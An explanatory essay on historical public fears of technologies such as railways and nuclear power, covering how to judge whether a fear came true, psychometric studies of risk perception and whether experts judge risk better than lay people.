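# Public fears about new technologies and the harms that followed

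## What does it mean for a public fear about a technology to come true?

A public fear about a technology is a worry, common among non-experts, that the technology will do harm. Railways, electricity, nuclear power, pesticides and mobile phones all aroused such fears, and artificial intelligence (AI) does so now. Doubts of this kind appear in the earliest surviving writing about technology, as the philosopher Christian Vater says in *Demonized inventions* (Onusseit, 2023). In some cases the harm happened much as people expected, and in others it never happened or a different harm did. A few technologies killed large numbers of people while hardly anyone worried about them.

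The lessons people draw from this history are usually reassuring. After years of reading old predictions of doom for a podcast, Feifer (2018) concluded in *Why do we keep panicking over tech?* that the impact of an innovation is "almost never as bad as predicted". Some commentators use the same history to dismiss fears of AI. Checking claims like these requires deciding whose fears count and what would have to happen for a fear to come true.

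### Whose fear was it?

Feifer's sources include the composer John Philip Sousa, who wondered in 1906 whether mothers with phonographs would stop singing to their babies, and a doctor who in 1896 listed a displaced womb among the dangers of cycling for women. Each of these is one person's opinion. The World Economic Forum's *Fears about technology are nothing new* cites Thomas Carlyle and John Stuart Mill on the flood of print, and Plato on writing. Their writings show what a small educated elite disliked, but they are poor evidence of what a clerk or a mill hand worried about. The article also mentions a Victorian belief that the telephone would cause deafness, without naming anyone who held it.

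An alarm is a public warning, from a specialist or anyone else, that a technology is dangerous. The doctor who wrote about cycling raised one. An alarm becomes a public fear only if large numbers of lay people take it up.

The most famous fear about railways probably rests on a warning that was never issued. In the usual telling, a Bavarian medical board advised around 1835 that the state should ban steam travel because the speed would give passengers a "delirium furiosum". If people insisted on travelling, a six-foot fence should at least spare onlookers the sight. Joerges (1994), in *Expertise Lost*, retraced the search for this document. The Prussian historian Heinrich von Treitschke cited it in the nineteenth century, and later historians cited him or one another, mostly to show that early fears of a technology turn out to be unwarranted. Researchers searched the Bavarian archives but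 never found the report, and the transport archive in Nuremberg eventually concluded that it had never existed. Deutinger (2012), in *Über „fortschaffende Mechanik“ und „eiserne Kunststraßen“*, also calls it a legend that still appears in history books. Bavarian scholars did assess a railway proposal in 1815, but their doubts concerned mechanical faults, cost and whether railways would be useful outside a few suitable districts.

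Since the mid-1930s, opinion polls have supplied the most direct evidence that a fear was widespread. Pollsters put the same question to a representative sample, ideally year after year. But a respondent who has never thought about a hazard can still answer "very concerned" when an interviewer brings it up, because the answer doesn't commit them to doing anything. Poll results are more convincing if people also changed what they bought or how they voted. For earlier periods, historians have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the volume of press coverage over many years, letters to editors, petitions, protests and refusals to use the technology. Press evidence is weak alone, because editors print what sells and choose which letters to publish, but it is stronger when it agrees with other evidence.

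Widespread concern counts as a public fear even if it does not amount to panic. In his interview with Onusseit, Vater distinguishes concern, which he thinks a democracy needs, from panic, which "typically leads to uncontrolled running away".

### Verdicts, and what a verdict requires

Once a fear is on record, there are six things it can turn out to have been.

| Verdict | What has to be true |
|---|---|
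| Borne out | The harm occurred, by the mechanism people feared and on roughly the scale they feared |
| Overblown | The harm did not occur, or was far smaller than people feared, and prevention does not explain why |
| Misdirected | The technology did serious harm, but not the harm people feared |
| Averted | The harm did not occur, and there is evidence that action against it is the reason |
| Miss | A serious harm occurred without widespread public fear beforehand |
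| Unresolved | The evidence cannot yet settle whether the harm occurred or whether the technology caused it |

Harm here means damage that later evidence attributes to the technology, measured in deaths, illness, money or lost work where anyone has counted them. "Overblown" and "averted" fears can look the same because little harm followed in either case. Telling them apart takes evidence about what people did to prevent the harm and whether it worked.

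Judging whether a fear came true requires five facts: when the fear was documented, how widespread it was, exactly which harm people feared, what happened, and who raised the alarm first. The date matters because a fear that spreads after the first deaths is a reaction to a visible hazard, and so deserves less credit as foresight than one that came before them. The source matters to anyone who wants to treat public anxiety as independent evidence, because a fear that lay people took from scientists mostly repeats what the scientists already knew, while one that lay people raised first may add something.

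Of the five, the exact harm is the easiest to get wrong, and the Victorian railway shows how much turns on it.

### The Victorian railway: one technology, several fears

Modern writers often cite the fear of "railway madness." History Facts' *People thought trains would cause “railway madmen”* reports that sensational newspaper stories persuaded readers that high speeds were causing an epidemic of madmen in England. Some physicians warned that the jolting of frequent travel could damage the brain, and medical journals discussed how to spot a latent case before he attacked someone. No such epidemic occurred, so the fear was overblown in that form, and it faded as trains became more common.

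The related fear of sharing a carriage with a madman, whatever had made him mad, needs to be judged separately. Milne-Smith (2016), in *On the trail of madness*, searched digitised Victorian newspapers and found two decades of stories about madmen on trains, which then seemed to stop suddenly. Passengers did face some danger from strangers in closed compartments. Baxter (2023), in *Perceptions and Representations of Railways and Crime in Britain, 1820-1900*, collected 165 reported cases of violent crime on trains: 161 sexual offences and four murders. The murders accounted for about 81% of the articles. Readers who learned from the papers to fear a murderer were fearing the rarest of these crimes, and the reported sexual offences can only be a part of those committed.

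Victorian doctors described a condition called "railway spine", in which people who came out of a crash apparently unhurt later developed a range of physical disorders. Harrington (2007), in *The Railway Accident*, argues that systematic medical theories of psychological trauma in the modern West began with these patients. A historian who recorded only that "people feared that trains would harm the mind" could judge the fear true because railway crashes can injure the mind, or false because riding in trains does not drive people mad.

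Fear of dying in a railway crash is much better documented than fear of madness. Baxter measured the share of articles in a large digitised collection that referred to railway accidents. It reached 4.37% in 1853, after widely reported accidents at Mangotsfield and Straffan, and almost never fell below 3% before the late 1880s, roughly level with the share for political reform. A keyword search also catches passing mentions, so the figure measures attention more than fear. Letters to newspapers are more direct evidence of fear. *The Times* printed a long run of them around 1840, many from people who signed themselves as regular passengers and accused the companies of negligence. In 1862 the *Saturday Review* suggested that "pre-arranged homicide" would be a better name for railway accidents. Harrington, in a chapter that Calder (2003) quotes in *The golden age of railways*, describes a public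 that feared accidents and thought nearly all of them preventable.

People kept travelling by train despite these fears, making some 250 million journeys in 1867. American Heritage's *railway neurosis and birth psychotherapy* compares the American fear of trains to today's fear of flying. The comparison is helpful because many people who are afraid of flying still fly.

Railways did kill people. The Board of Trade's *Report upon the Accidents which have occurred on Railways* for 1856 lists 281 people killed in Great Britain and Ireland. Of these, 27 were passengers, and the report attributed all but eight of the passengers' deaths to their own carelessness. Papers Past's *Railway Accidents in 1876* gives 1,286 deaths for that year, including 38 passengers killed by causes beyond their control. For 1890, the Wellingborough & Kettering News' *The Railway Death-Rate* gives 1,076 deaths, including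 18 passengers who were not at fault. A single crash could kill far more passengers than that. At Armagh in 1889, a runaway set of carriages collided with an oncoming train and 80 people died, many of them children, according to Google Arts & Culture's *Death, Danger and Disaster on the Early Railway*.

Whether those numbers confirm the fear again depends on how it is worded. Trains did crash and kill passengers every year, but a person who took the train was not likely to die. William Farr, the statistician at the General Register Office, calculated from the companies' returns for 1866 to 1868 that about 35 passengers died a year, so the odds of surviving any one journey were better than eight million to one. He judged the railway safer than a horse or a carriage. But an average journey lasted perhaps half an hour, and for someone who spent the whole year on trains the risk came to about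 two in a thousand, which he refused to call negligible. He also distrusted the returns. Death certificates for 1868 showed 797 people killed on the railways, while the Board of Trade counted 150, partly because companies were unlikely to report people who died weeks after an accident.

The angry letter-writers were right on their main point, that accidents were preventable, and this is the best supported of the public's beliefs. Government inspectors investigated 71 accidents in 1856 and found that unavoidable circumstances contributed to only seven and were the sole cause of only three. They blamed missing signals, badly designed points and trains without enough brakes. The Board of Trade had sent the companies a circular about brakes in 1844. The public also suspected that directors were saving money at passengers' expense, but that is harder to prove from an inspector's report.

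That anger may also have produced some of the safety Farr measured, and so averted part of the feared harm. By his account, the risk of death had fallen fivefold since the 1840s because the companies dreaded paying compensation to the families of wealthy passengers.

The public's fear for life on the railways was partly misdirected, because it focused on passengers while most of the dead were workers. Railway workers and contractors' men made up 142 of the 281 people killed in 1856, and 673 of the 1,286 killed in 1876. Baxter notes that when a worker died, newspapers were as keen to stress the danger to passengers as the death itself.

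The public was right about railway accidents, but mostly after they had started happening, so the fear was not much of a forecast. Baxter reads the arguments about railways before 1830 as ill-defined and as having more to do with dislike of modernity than with experience of trains. That began to change in September 1830, when a locomotive fatally injured the politician William Huskisson at the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester line. The debate peaked in the early 1840s, after lines and collisions had both multiplied.

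### Hindsight, vague fears and counting

Hindsight bias makes people who know an outcome think it was more predictable than it was, so failed fears look sillier than they were. Helmuth Trischler of the Deutsches Museum told Onusseit that early reactions to the railway were "completely understandable" in their time, although many such fears did not materialize. Travelling by train at 30 kilometres an hour was outside nearly everyone's experience, and nobody in 1830 had data on how years of jolting affected the brain.

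Hindsight also affects which fears people remember. A fear that came true soon looks like common sense, so nobody collects it as a curiosity. Lists of foolish Victorian worries include railway madness but not railway crashes. Feifer and his collaborator read old warnings about "innovations now taken for granted", which excludes any technology that people gave up because it was dangerous. A collection built this way would make fears look overblown even if half of them had come true.

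A fear can be scored only if it is specific enough to be shown wrong, which means naming in advance the harm, the people who would suffer it and its rough scale. Harrington, in *The Neuroses of the Railway*, finds that much of the opposition to railways shared the idea that they were unnatural and at odds with the countryside, the social order and the human constitution. In 1836 the newspaper *John Bull* predicted that they would "destroy the face of the country". Railways did change it, but whether they destroyed it is a matter of taste. Fears such as "it will harm society" or "it will corrupt the young" have the same problem.

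Even a precise fear may be about a chance rather than a certainty. Someone who thinks a technology has a one in ten chance of causing a disaster is not proved wrong if no disaster happens. Judging whether their estimate was good requires many cases and a way of comparing them.

The base rate is the share of cases in a defined class that had a given outcome. The sociologist Allan Mazur, for instance, tried to count the share of past alarms that proved true. The reference class is the set of past cases with which one compares a new case. People often disagree mainly about which reference class to choose, since AI will look safer compared with the phonograph and the bicycle than with nuclear weapons.

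A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If the public worries about harmless technologies as often as about dangerous ones, the ratio is one, and the worry gives no information about the danger. The higher the ratio, the more strongly public worry suggests that a technology is dangerous.

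## What makes ordinary people see a technology as dangerous?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have asked lay people to rate long lists of hazards and then looked for what the most frightening ones have in common, an approach they call the psychometric paradigm. Its main finding is that people judge a hazard not only by how many deaths it causes but also by qualities such as whether it could kill many people at once and whether anyone can control it. If those qualities usually accompany real danger, public worry is a useful guide to it. Otherwise, people will probably worry too much about hazards that have those qualities and too little about hazards that lack them.

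### Reading preferences from accident records

The paradigm began as a reply to Chauncey Starr, an engineer and dean at the University of California, Los Angeles. In 1969 Starr tried to work out how much risk people accept, without asking them. He assumed that society had reached, by trial and error, a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of each activity. Existing death rates would then reveal how much risk people were willing to tolerate, so economists call the method "revealed preferences".

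Starr reported three patterns. People seemed to accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as food preservatives, for the same benefit. The risk they accepted rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity that was twice as beneficial could be eight times as deadly and still be accepted. People also seemed to judge whether other risks were acceptable by comparing them with the death rate from disease.

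In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) reworked Starr's figures and found that his results depended heavily on a few choices. Starr's cube relationship came partly from miners, whose accident rates rose with about the third power of their wages. But most of a miner's wage pays for ordinary labour, and when Otway and Cohen subtracted two dollars an hour for that, the relationship became roughly a straight line. Starr's voluntary activities fitted a power of 1.8 better than a cube. His curve for involuntary risks had only four points, and he had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because it had no benefit figure. The other three gave roughly a sixth power. The refitted curves for voluntary and involuntary risks crossed, so the ratio between them was not a constant 1,000.

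Even with better data, the method would have been flawed, because accident statistics record how many people died, while people choose according to how dangerous they think something is. Someone who used a product without knowing it was harmful, for example, had not accepted the risk.

### Asking people instead

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein, Stephen Read and Barbara Combs put Starr's question directly to lay people in "How Safe Is Safe Enough?" (1978). Their 76 participants were Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and members' husbands. The researchers asked them about 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, pesticides, cars, handguns, bicycles, surgery and smoking.

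Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, describe the procedure, which they later repeated. Some participants judged only the benefits of each item to society, and others judged only the risk of dying from it. Those judging risk gave the least risky item a 10 and scaled the rest against it, so a 200 meant twenty times as risky. Everyone then said whether each risk was too high, acceptable or lower than it needed to be. Finally, they rated every item on nine seven-point scales:

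- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed understand the risk
- how well science understands it
- whether skill or care can prevent death or injury
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it "on the level of a gut reaction"
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

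People said an item should be safer in half of all their judgements, and that its risk was acceptable in only 40%. This is hard to reconcile with Starr's assumption that society had already found the right balance. Starr was partly right about benefits. People tolerated somewhat more risk from activities they thought more useful, but the correlations were modest, at 0.42 and 0.31 in the two groups.

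The nine ratings overlapped a good deal. Hazards that people rated as voluntary, for example, also tended to be rated as controllable and well understood. Factor analysis summarises such overlaps. The researchers first average each rating across participants, which gives every hazard nine scores. They then calculate how strongly each pair of scales correlates across the 30 hazards. A computer uses those correlations to find the weighted combination of scales that captures as much of the variation as possible, and then a second combination, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the rest. Each combination is a factor, and a scale's correlation with a factor is its "loading". In 1978 two factors captured 80% of the variation in the nine ratings, so the researchers could plot each hazard as a point on a flat map with little loss of information.

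Researchers name the factors themselves after seeing which scales load on them. The 1978 team chose "technological risk" and "severity". The names now commonly used, "unknown risk" and "dread risk", come from later work on 90 hazards and 18 qualities, which Slovic made widely known in a 1987 article. A hazard scores high on dread risk if people see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in how it distributes risks and benefits. It scores high on unknown risk if its effects are new, delayed, hard to observe and poorly understood by both scientists and the people exposed.

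Nuclear reactors and genetic technology, listed in the questionnaires as "DNA technology", rated high on both dread and obscurity. Cars, bicycles and power mowers rated low on both. People found diagnostic X-rays, microwave ovens and contraceptives obscure but did not much dread them. They dreaded coal mining and commercial aviation but thought they understood them.

X-rays and nuclear power both involve radiation, but people judged them differently. In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) found that nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality. People saw X-rays as more voluntary, more familiar, less catastrophic and less likely to kill. The circumstances in which people encountered radiation evidently mattered more to them than the radiation itself.

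Of the two factors, dread better predicts how risky people consider a hazard and how strictly they want the government to regulate it. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reanalysed data from 95 lay people. Average risk ratings correlated at 0.68 with dread and 0.71 with the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal, but only 0.05 with familiarity and –0.05 with voluntariness, which Starr had put at the centre of his account.

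### Why a small accident can cause great alarm

In 1979 a serious accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time, and experts expected few if any later cancers. But it led to stricter regulation, higher construction costs and less use of reactors around the world. No formula based on the number of deaths would have predicted these effects. Slovic and colleagues explain them by the accident's signal value, which is how strongly an accident suggests that a technology is less well understood than people had thought and that worse may follow.

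Researchers asked 21 women to rate ten invented accidents. Five involved familiar processes, such as a bus that skidded on ice and killed 27 people, or a meteorite that hit a stadium and killed 4,000. The other five hinted at a wider problem, such as a partial meltdown that killed one person, or a mysterious illness that killed ten workers in a genetics laboratory. The women's ratings of suffering and grief rose with the number of deaths. Their ratings of how much they would worry, and how much effort should go into preventing a repeat, rose with how much the accident revealed about the hazard. But most of the revealing accidents killed few people, so the ten scenarios could not cleanly separate the two influences.

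A second study avoided that difficulty by fixing the toll at one or two deaths. For each of 30 hazards, 78 students rated how far such an accident would serve as a warning. This rating, called signal value, correlated at 0.58 with the hazard's position on the dread factor, at 0.71 with its position on the unknown factor, and at 0.92 with the two combined. Being poorly understood therefore mattered more than dread here, although it has little to do with how risky people say a technology is in general.

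A strong reaction to an accident with a new technology can be sensible. If the technology has been in use for only a few years, a single failure of its safety systems may be a large part of the evidence about how often they fail, whereas one more fatal car crash hardly changes an estimate based on millions of earlier journeys. The reaction becomes a mistake if the accident revealed less than it seemed to, or if people never lower their estimate of the risk again after years of safe operation. News coverage and official responses can also intensify the reaction, an effect researchers call social amplification.

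### The same 30 hazards in 2013

Fox-Glassman and Weber gave the 1978 questionnaire to Americans recruited through an online labour market in August 2013, and kept the answers of 75. These participants were more varied than the League's members, though they also leaned left. They ranked the hazards in nearly the same order as in the original study, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. Handguns and nuclear power were rated riskiest, and food colouring and food preservatives were still among the least risky.

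Two factors again summarised the nine ratings and captured 84% of the variation, but the loadings show that the make-up of the factors had shifted. A loading near 1 means that a quality rises and falls closely with the factor, and one near 0 means that it hardly does.

| Quality of the hazard | Unknown, 1978 | Unknown, 2013 | Dread, 1978 | Dread, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
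| Delayed | 0.70 | 0.83 | –0.45 | –0.18 |
| Not known to those exposed | 0.88 | 0.98 | –0.39 | 0.03 |
| Not known to science | 0.88 | 0.85 | –0.28 | –0.10 |
| Uncontrollable | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| New | 0.87 | 0.88 | –0.14 | 0.31 |
| Catastrophic | 0.62 | –0.18 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | –0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Likely to be fatal | 0.11 | –0.70 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

In 1978 the dread factor mostly reflected whether a mishap would kill. By 2013 it also reflected lack of control, catastrophe and, to a lesser degree, lack of choice, much as in the larger studies of the 1980s. It accounted for 37% of the variation, up from 21% in 1978.

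Ratings of some hazards had changed between 1978 and 2013. Nuclear power had been an outlier on both factors. In 2013 people still saw it as extremely catastrophic, but it ranked only tenth of the 30 hazards on unknown risk. Commercial aviation had become less dreaded as its accident record improved. Vaccinations had risen on both factors, and so had school and college football. Fox-Glassman and Weber link the football result to publicity about concussion and the vaccine result to loud public doubts, which grew despite the overwhelming scientific consensus. These explanations are guesses, because two small and different samples can't show why a rating changed. People had also become more tolerant of the hazards overall. Only 26% of judgements were that an item should be safer, about half the share in 1978.

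In 2013, people rated hazards that scored higher on dread as riskier, but they rated hazards that scored higher on unknown risk as *less* risky, by about the same amount. The second result conflicts with the common idea that people fear what they do not understand. The likely reason is that people were asked about the risk of dying, and the well-understood hazards on the list include handguns, smoking and cars, which kill many people. When Fox-Glassman and Weber entered all nine scales separately, newer hazards got higher risk ratings, but so did more controllable ones. With nine overlapping scales and only 30 hazards, estimates for single scales are unstable.

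### People worry less about what they like

People who enjoy a technology may also think it is safer. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic, in which people use a general good or bad feeling about something as a shortcut for judging both its dangers and its benefits. A technology they like then seems both useful and safe, even though many useful things are dangerous.

Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, found the same kind of pattern when they reanalysed 84 of the 90 hazards in Slovic's larger data set. Hazards that gave people more personal pleasure got lower ratings for both dread and risk, after allowing for the hazards' other qualities. Economic benefits had a similar but weaker effect. Gregory and Mendelsohn concluded that a "risk" rating reflects whether people think a technology leaves them better or worse off, as well as how dangerous they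 think it is. This explanation differs slightly from the idea that people judge risk by how they feel about a technology, and averages like these can't be used to distinguish the two.

Neither the 1978 study nor the 2013 one found an overall relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit. This doesn't rule out the affect heuristic, because in both studies some people rated the risks and others rated the benefits, so neither could show whether a person who likes a technology thinks it safer. Research on individuals suggests that people differ. In a 1983 study that Slovic and colleagues describe, Tiemann and Tiemann found one group that thought highly beneficial activities were low in risk, as the affect heuristic implies. Another group saw some activities as both risky and highly beneficial, and others as low in both. Averaging the two groups could easily hide both patterns.

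Public worry about a technology may fade because people have come to enjoy it, even if no one has learned anything new about its dangers.

### Do the averages exaggerate?

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg has argued that the model looks powerful mainly because its supporters analyse averages. Averaging across people removes most of their disagreements and errors, so the averages are easier to predict than any one person's opinion.

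Slovic and colleagues' own figures give the charge some support. They tested whether, among the same 95 people, those who dreaded a given hazard more also thought it riskier. The average correlation with perceived risk fell from 0.68 to 0.19 for dread and from 0.71 to 0.26 for fatal consequences. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so dread went from accounting for about 46% of the variation in perceived risk to under 4%. For nuclear power the correlations were somewhat higher but still low, at 0.24 for dread and 0.37 for fatal consequences.

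Low figures would be likely even if the theory is right, because one person's careless answer counts for much more in individual data than in averages, and people use rating scales differently. Also, if everyone dreads nuclear power equally, dread will not correlate with their other answers or explain their disagreements, however much it contributes to their fear. Gardner and colleagues avoided this problem in 1982 by questioning 367 people with very different views of nuclear power, including environmental campaigners, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers. They found many of the same relationships that the averages had shown.

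The objection therefore limits what the model can explain. The model explains fairly well why the public as a whole fears nuclear power more than X-rays, which is the kind of fact that matters for judging public fears, but it does much less to explain why one person fears nuclear power and a neighbour does not.

The choice of scales may also shape the results. People rate whatever qualities a researcher asks about, including ones they would not have thought of themselves. When Earle and Lindell asked open-ended questions about industrial hazards, nobody mentioned effects on future generations, although people rate these as important when a questionnaire includes them.

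### Is dread an emotion?

Critics of public opinion often treat dread as a gut feeling that overrides the facts, and Gregory and Mendelsohn's analysis gives them some support. People's estimates of how many deaths a hazard causes in an average year predicted how risky they called it, but hardly predicted how much they dreaded it. The threat to future generations was the strongest predictor of both perceived risk and dread. They warned that making a technology statistically safer might therefore do little to reduce dread. The finding that expected deaths hardly predict dread is a little fragile, however. When they grouped the ratings and death estimates into three levels each, expected deaths did predict dread, although less strongly than they predicted perceived risk.

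In *Judging dread*, Griffiths (2015) tested the role of emotion more directly. He gave 1,838 people in 28 countries questionnaires about the qualities that make up dread, some worded neutrally and others emotionally. The emotional wording mainly affected answers about personal control and voluntary choice. It did not change how severe people thought the consequences would be, and severity had a much larger influence on the dread factor than control or choice did. Griffiths concluded that the factor is primarily an unemotional measure of severity. However, emotional wording on a questionnaire provokes people less than a real accident does, so emotion may play a larger part outside the study.

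People can be right or wrong about how severe a technology's harms could be. If someone dreads a technology because they believe it could kill thousands, engineers or historians can check that belief. The "gut reaction" question explains little on its own, since it comes close to asking people whether they fear the things they call dangerous.

### Trust and worldview

The original questionnaires had no questions about trust or blame, so reanalysing them can't show how much either matters. But Gregory and Mendelsohn found that catastrophic potential and personal pleasure both affected the perceived risk of technologies more than that of consumer products or personal activities. They suggest, as one explanation, that people may be wary of things that a corporation or someone else controls. If so, trust would matter most when people can do little to protect themselves.

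In 1982 the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected more broadly that the psychometric studies concentrate on individual minds and neglect the social processes that determine which dangers a society worries about. That same year, Otway and Thomas thought that arguments about risk were often really about whether institutions had the right to decide and whether they shared out the harms and benefits fairly. Slovic and colleagues replied that knowing how people think about risk can still inform policy, even if it does not settle every question.

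The psychometric data suggest that something besides the nine qualities affects how people judge risk. The League's members and a group of students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, but members of the Active Club, a business and professional group, ranked it eighth. Club members also thought pesticides and spray cans were much safer than the others did. Yet *Rating the Risks* reports that all the groups rated the items quite similarly on the nine qualities. Club members largely agreed that nuclear power was dreaded and potentially catastrophic, but they gave this less weight when they judged its risk. Worldview is a plausible reason for the difference, although the studies did not measure it.

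### Where public fear should go wrong

The model predicts that fear will exceed harm for dreaded, unfamiliar hazards and fall short of it for familiar, voluntary ones. The first prediction has stronger evidence, though more for dread than for unfamiliarity. People do not reliably call a technology risky because it is new or poorly understood, but they do react more strongly when something goes wrong with it. Fear of a new technology should therefore jump after an early accident, even a small one.

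Familiarity does not always lead people to underestimate a hazard. The League's members ranked cars as the second riskiest item on the list, and people in 2013 still ranked smoking near the top. X-rays are a better example of a familiar hazard that people underestimate. The League ranked them 22nd of 30, while a panel of experts ranked them seventh. People are most likely to underestimate hazards that do their harm slowly, to one person at a time, in a setting that feels safe.

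Dread may also have led people to overestimate the danger of nuclear power. *Rating the Risks* reports that almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous for nuclear power, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, an official American assessment of 1975, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and that the odds against it were about two million to one in any year with 100 reactors running. The figures are not quite comparable, because the official one leaves out later deaths from cancer, which respondents may have included. A few decades of operation also can't confirm such long odds, so a good safety record is weak evidence that the public was wrong about the most dreaded hazards.

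## Are experts more accurate than ordinary people about risk?

Comparing the public's view of nuclear power with an official safety study shows that lay people and specialists disagreed, but not who was right. To find that out, researchers need questions with answers they can check. They first took such questions from death statistics, and forecasting tournaments have recently provided many more. Experts tend to do better than lay people where they regularly learn whether they were right, but elsewhere they are often little better than anyone else.

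### Guessing what kills people

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues gave 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters 106 pairs of causes of death. The pairs came from a list of 41 causes, from smallpox, by then extinct in the United States, to heart disease. For each pair, participants judged which cause was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely.

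The students chose correctly 71% of the time and the League members 77%. Both groups could usually tell which cause was more common if it killed at least twice as many people as the other, but they made some large mistakes. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only about a fifth of participants thought strokes killed more. On average, the students judged accidental deaths to be 25 times as common as deaths from strokes.

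In another of the experiments, 74 students estimated how many Americans died from each cause in a year. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told some that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year and the others that electrocution killed 1,000. The table shows some of the estimates from students who were told the motor vehicle figure. The averages are geometric means, which a few very high guesses do not distort much.

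| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

The students put the causes in roughly the right order. On a logarithmic scale, their average estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual numbers, and the correlation was 0.91 for students given the electrocution figure. But the estimates covered far too narrow a range. Heart disease killed more than 300,000 times as many people as botulism, while the estimates for the two differed by a factor of about 70. Students given the motor vehicle figure tended to overestimate causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimate more common ones.

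People who are unsure of a number and guess towards the middle of the range will overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that people exaggerate rare dangers. Average estimates for 34 of the 41 causes were also higher among students given a starting figure of 50,000 than among those given 1,000.

Mistakes about particular causes of death are harder to explain as guesswork, because both groups of students made much the same ones. They gave tornadoes, floods and car accidents higher estimates than other causes of similar frequency, and gave asthma, diabetes and tuberculosis lower ones. They estimated that homicide killed about four times as many people as diabetes, but diabetes killed twice as many as homicide.

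News coverage may explain some of this. The researchers counted the deaths reported in 184 issues of the local newspaper. It reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicides were more common, and no deaths from diabetes or breast cancer. The number of reports was the best single predictor of which causes students would overestimate. This correlation doesn't show that coverage caused the errors, because dramatic deaths may stick in the memory and attract reporters for the same reasons. People who were warned about these likely sources of error still could not correct their answers.

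None of the participants were experts. In a commentary published the same year, the psychologist James Shanteau suggested repeating the work with people who deal with these deaths professionally, such as life insurance analysts. No one published such a study for more than twenty years.

### The study behind the experts' reputation

The best-known evidence that experts judge risk more accurately than ordinary people comes from a 1985 study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in which 15 experts and three lay groups rated the risk of the same 30 activities and technologies. The lay groups were students, members of the League of Women Voters and members of the Active Club. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) reports that the experts' ratings correlated with annual deaths at 0.92, compared with 0.62 for the League, 0.56 for the club and 0.50 for the students.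 Annual deaths therefore accounted for about 85% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only 25% to 38% of the variation in the lay ratings.

The experts considered X-rays, surgery, swimming and electric power riskier than the lay groups did, and nuclear power, police work and mountain climbing much less risky. If "risk" means the number of people a hazard kills in a year, the experts were clearly more accurate.

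Lay people may have meant something other than annual deaths by "risk," however. The researchers asked participants about the "risk of dying" across American society, but did not tell them that their answers would be compared with annual deaths. According to *Rating the Risks*, the researchers could predict the League's and students' ratings almost perfectly from how much people dreaded each hazard, how lethal they thought a mishap would be, and how many deaths they expected in normal and disastrous years. The experts' ratings were not related to any of the nine qualities on the questionnaire. Someone who knew how few people reactors kill in a normal year could still call nuclear power riskier than swimming because of what might happen in a disastrous one, and that answer would weaken the correlation with annual deaths just as a factual mistake would.

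The sample of fifteen experts was also small, and Wright and colleagues point out that none of them was likely to have real expertise in hazards as different as spray cans, mountain climbing and nuclear power. The researchers found death estimates for only 25 of the 30 items, and these varied in reliability. The estimates for handguns and commercial aviation came from counts of known victims, but those for nuclear and fossil-fuel power stations came from uncertain inferences about processes that scientists did not fully understand. The experts may have matched the official estimates on such items because they had read them.

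### Better tests, smaller differences

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed all nine studies that had compared experts with the public. They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately.

That second finding is easy to overinterpret, because only one of the nine studies, from 1985, had checked anyone's accuracy. Most of the others showed that toxicologists, nuclear scientists or computer specialists saw less danger in their own fields than lay people did, which could equally mean that the public exaggerated the danger or that the experts underestimated it. The experts also differed from the public in sex and education, which both correlate with how risky people say things are. In a Dutch study of the millennium bug, the computer fault that people feared would cause failures at the start of 2000, 93% of the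 experts were men, compared with 63% of the lay people, and 88% were highly educated, compared with 41%. The review therefore mainly shows that researchers had assumed experts were better judges of risk without testing this properly.

Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, followed Shanteau's suggestion. They compared students with life underwriters, whose job is to assess how likely insurance applicants are to die. To avoid disputes about the meaning of "risk", they asked directly how often various conditions kill people and how likely someone with a condition is to die of it.

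The underwriters did slightly better on several measures. They were more accurate about how many times more common or more lethal one condition was than another, but the students were just as good at estimating the figures for single conditions. Both groups ranked the conditions fairly well, overestimated the chances of dying, and underestimated the differences between conditions, much as the Oregon students had done in the 1970s.

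### Why experience often fails to teach

Fergus Bolger and George Wright had already proposed an explanation for results like these. In 1994 they reviewed studies of expert judgement in many fields and found good performance in six and poor performance in nine. They argued that experts do well when the task resembles what they do at work and when they can learn it from good data and from feedback about earlier judgements. They called the second condition "learnability".

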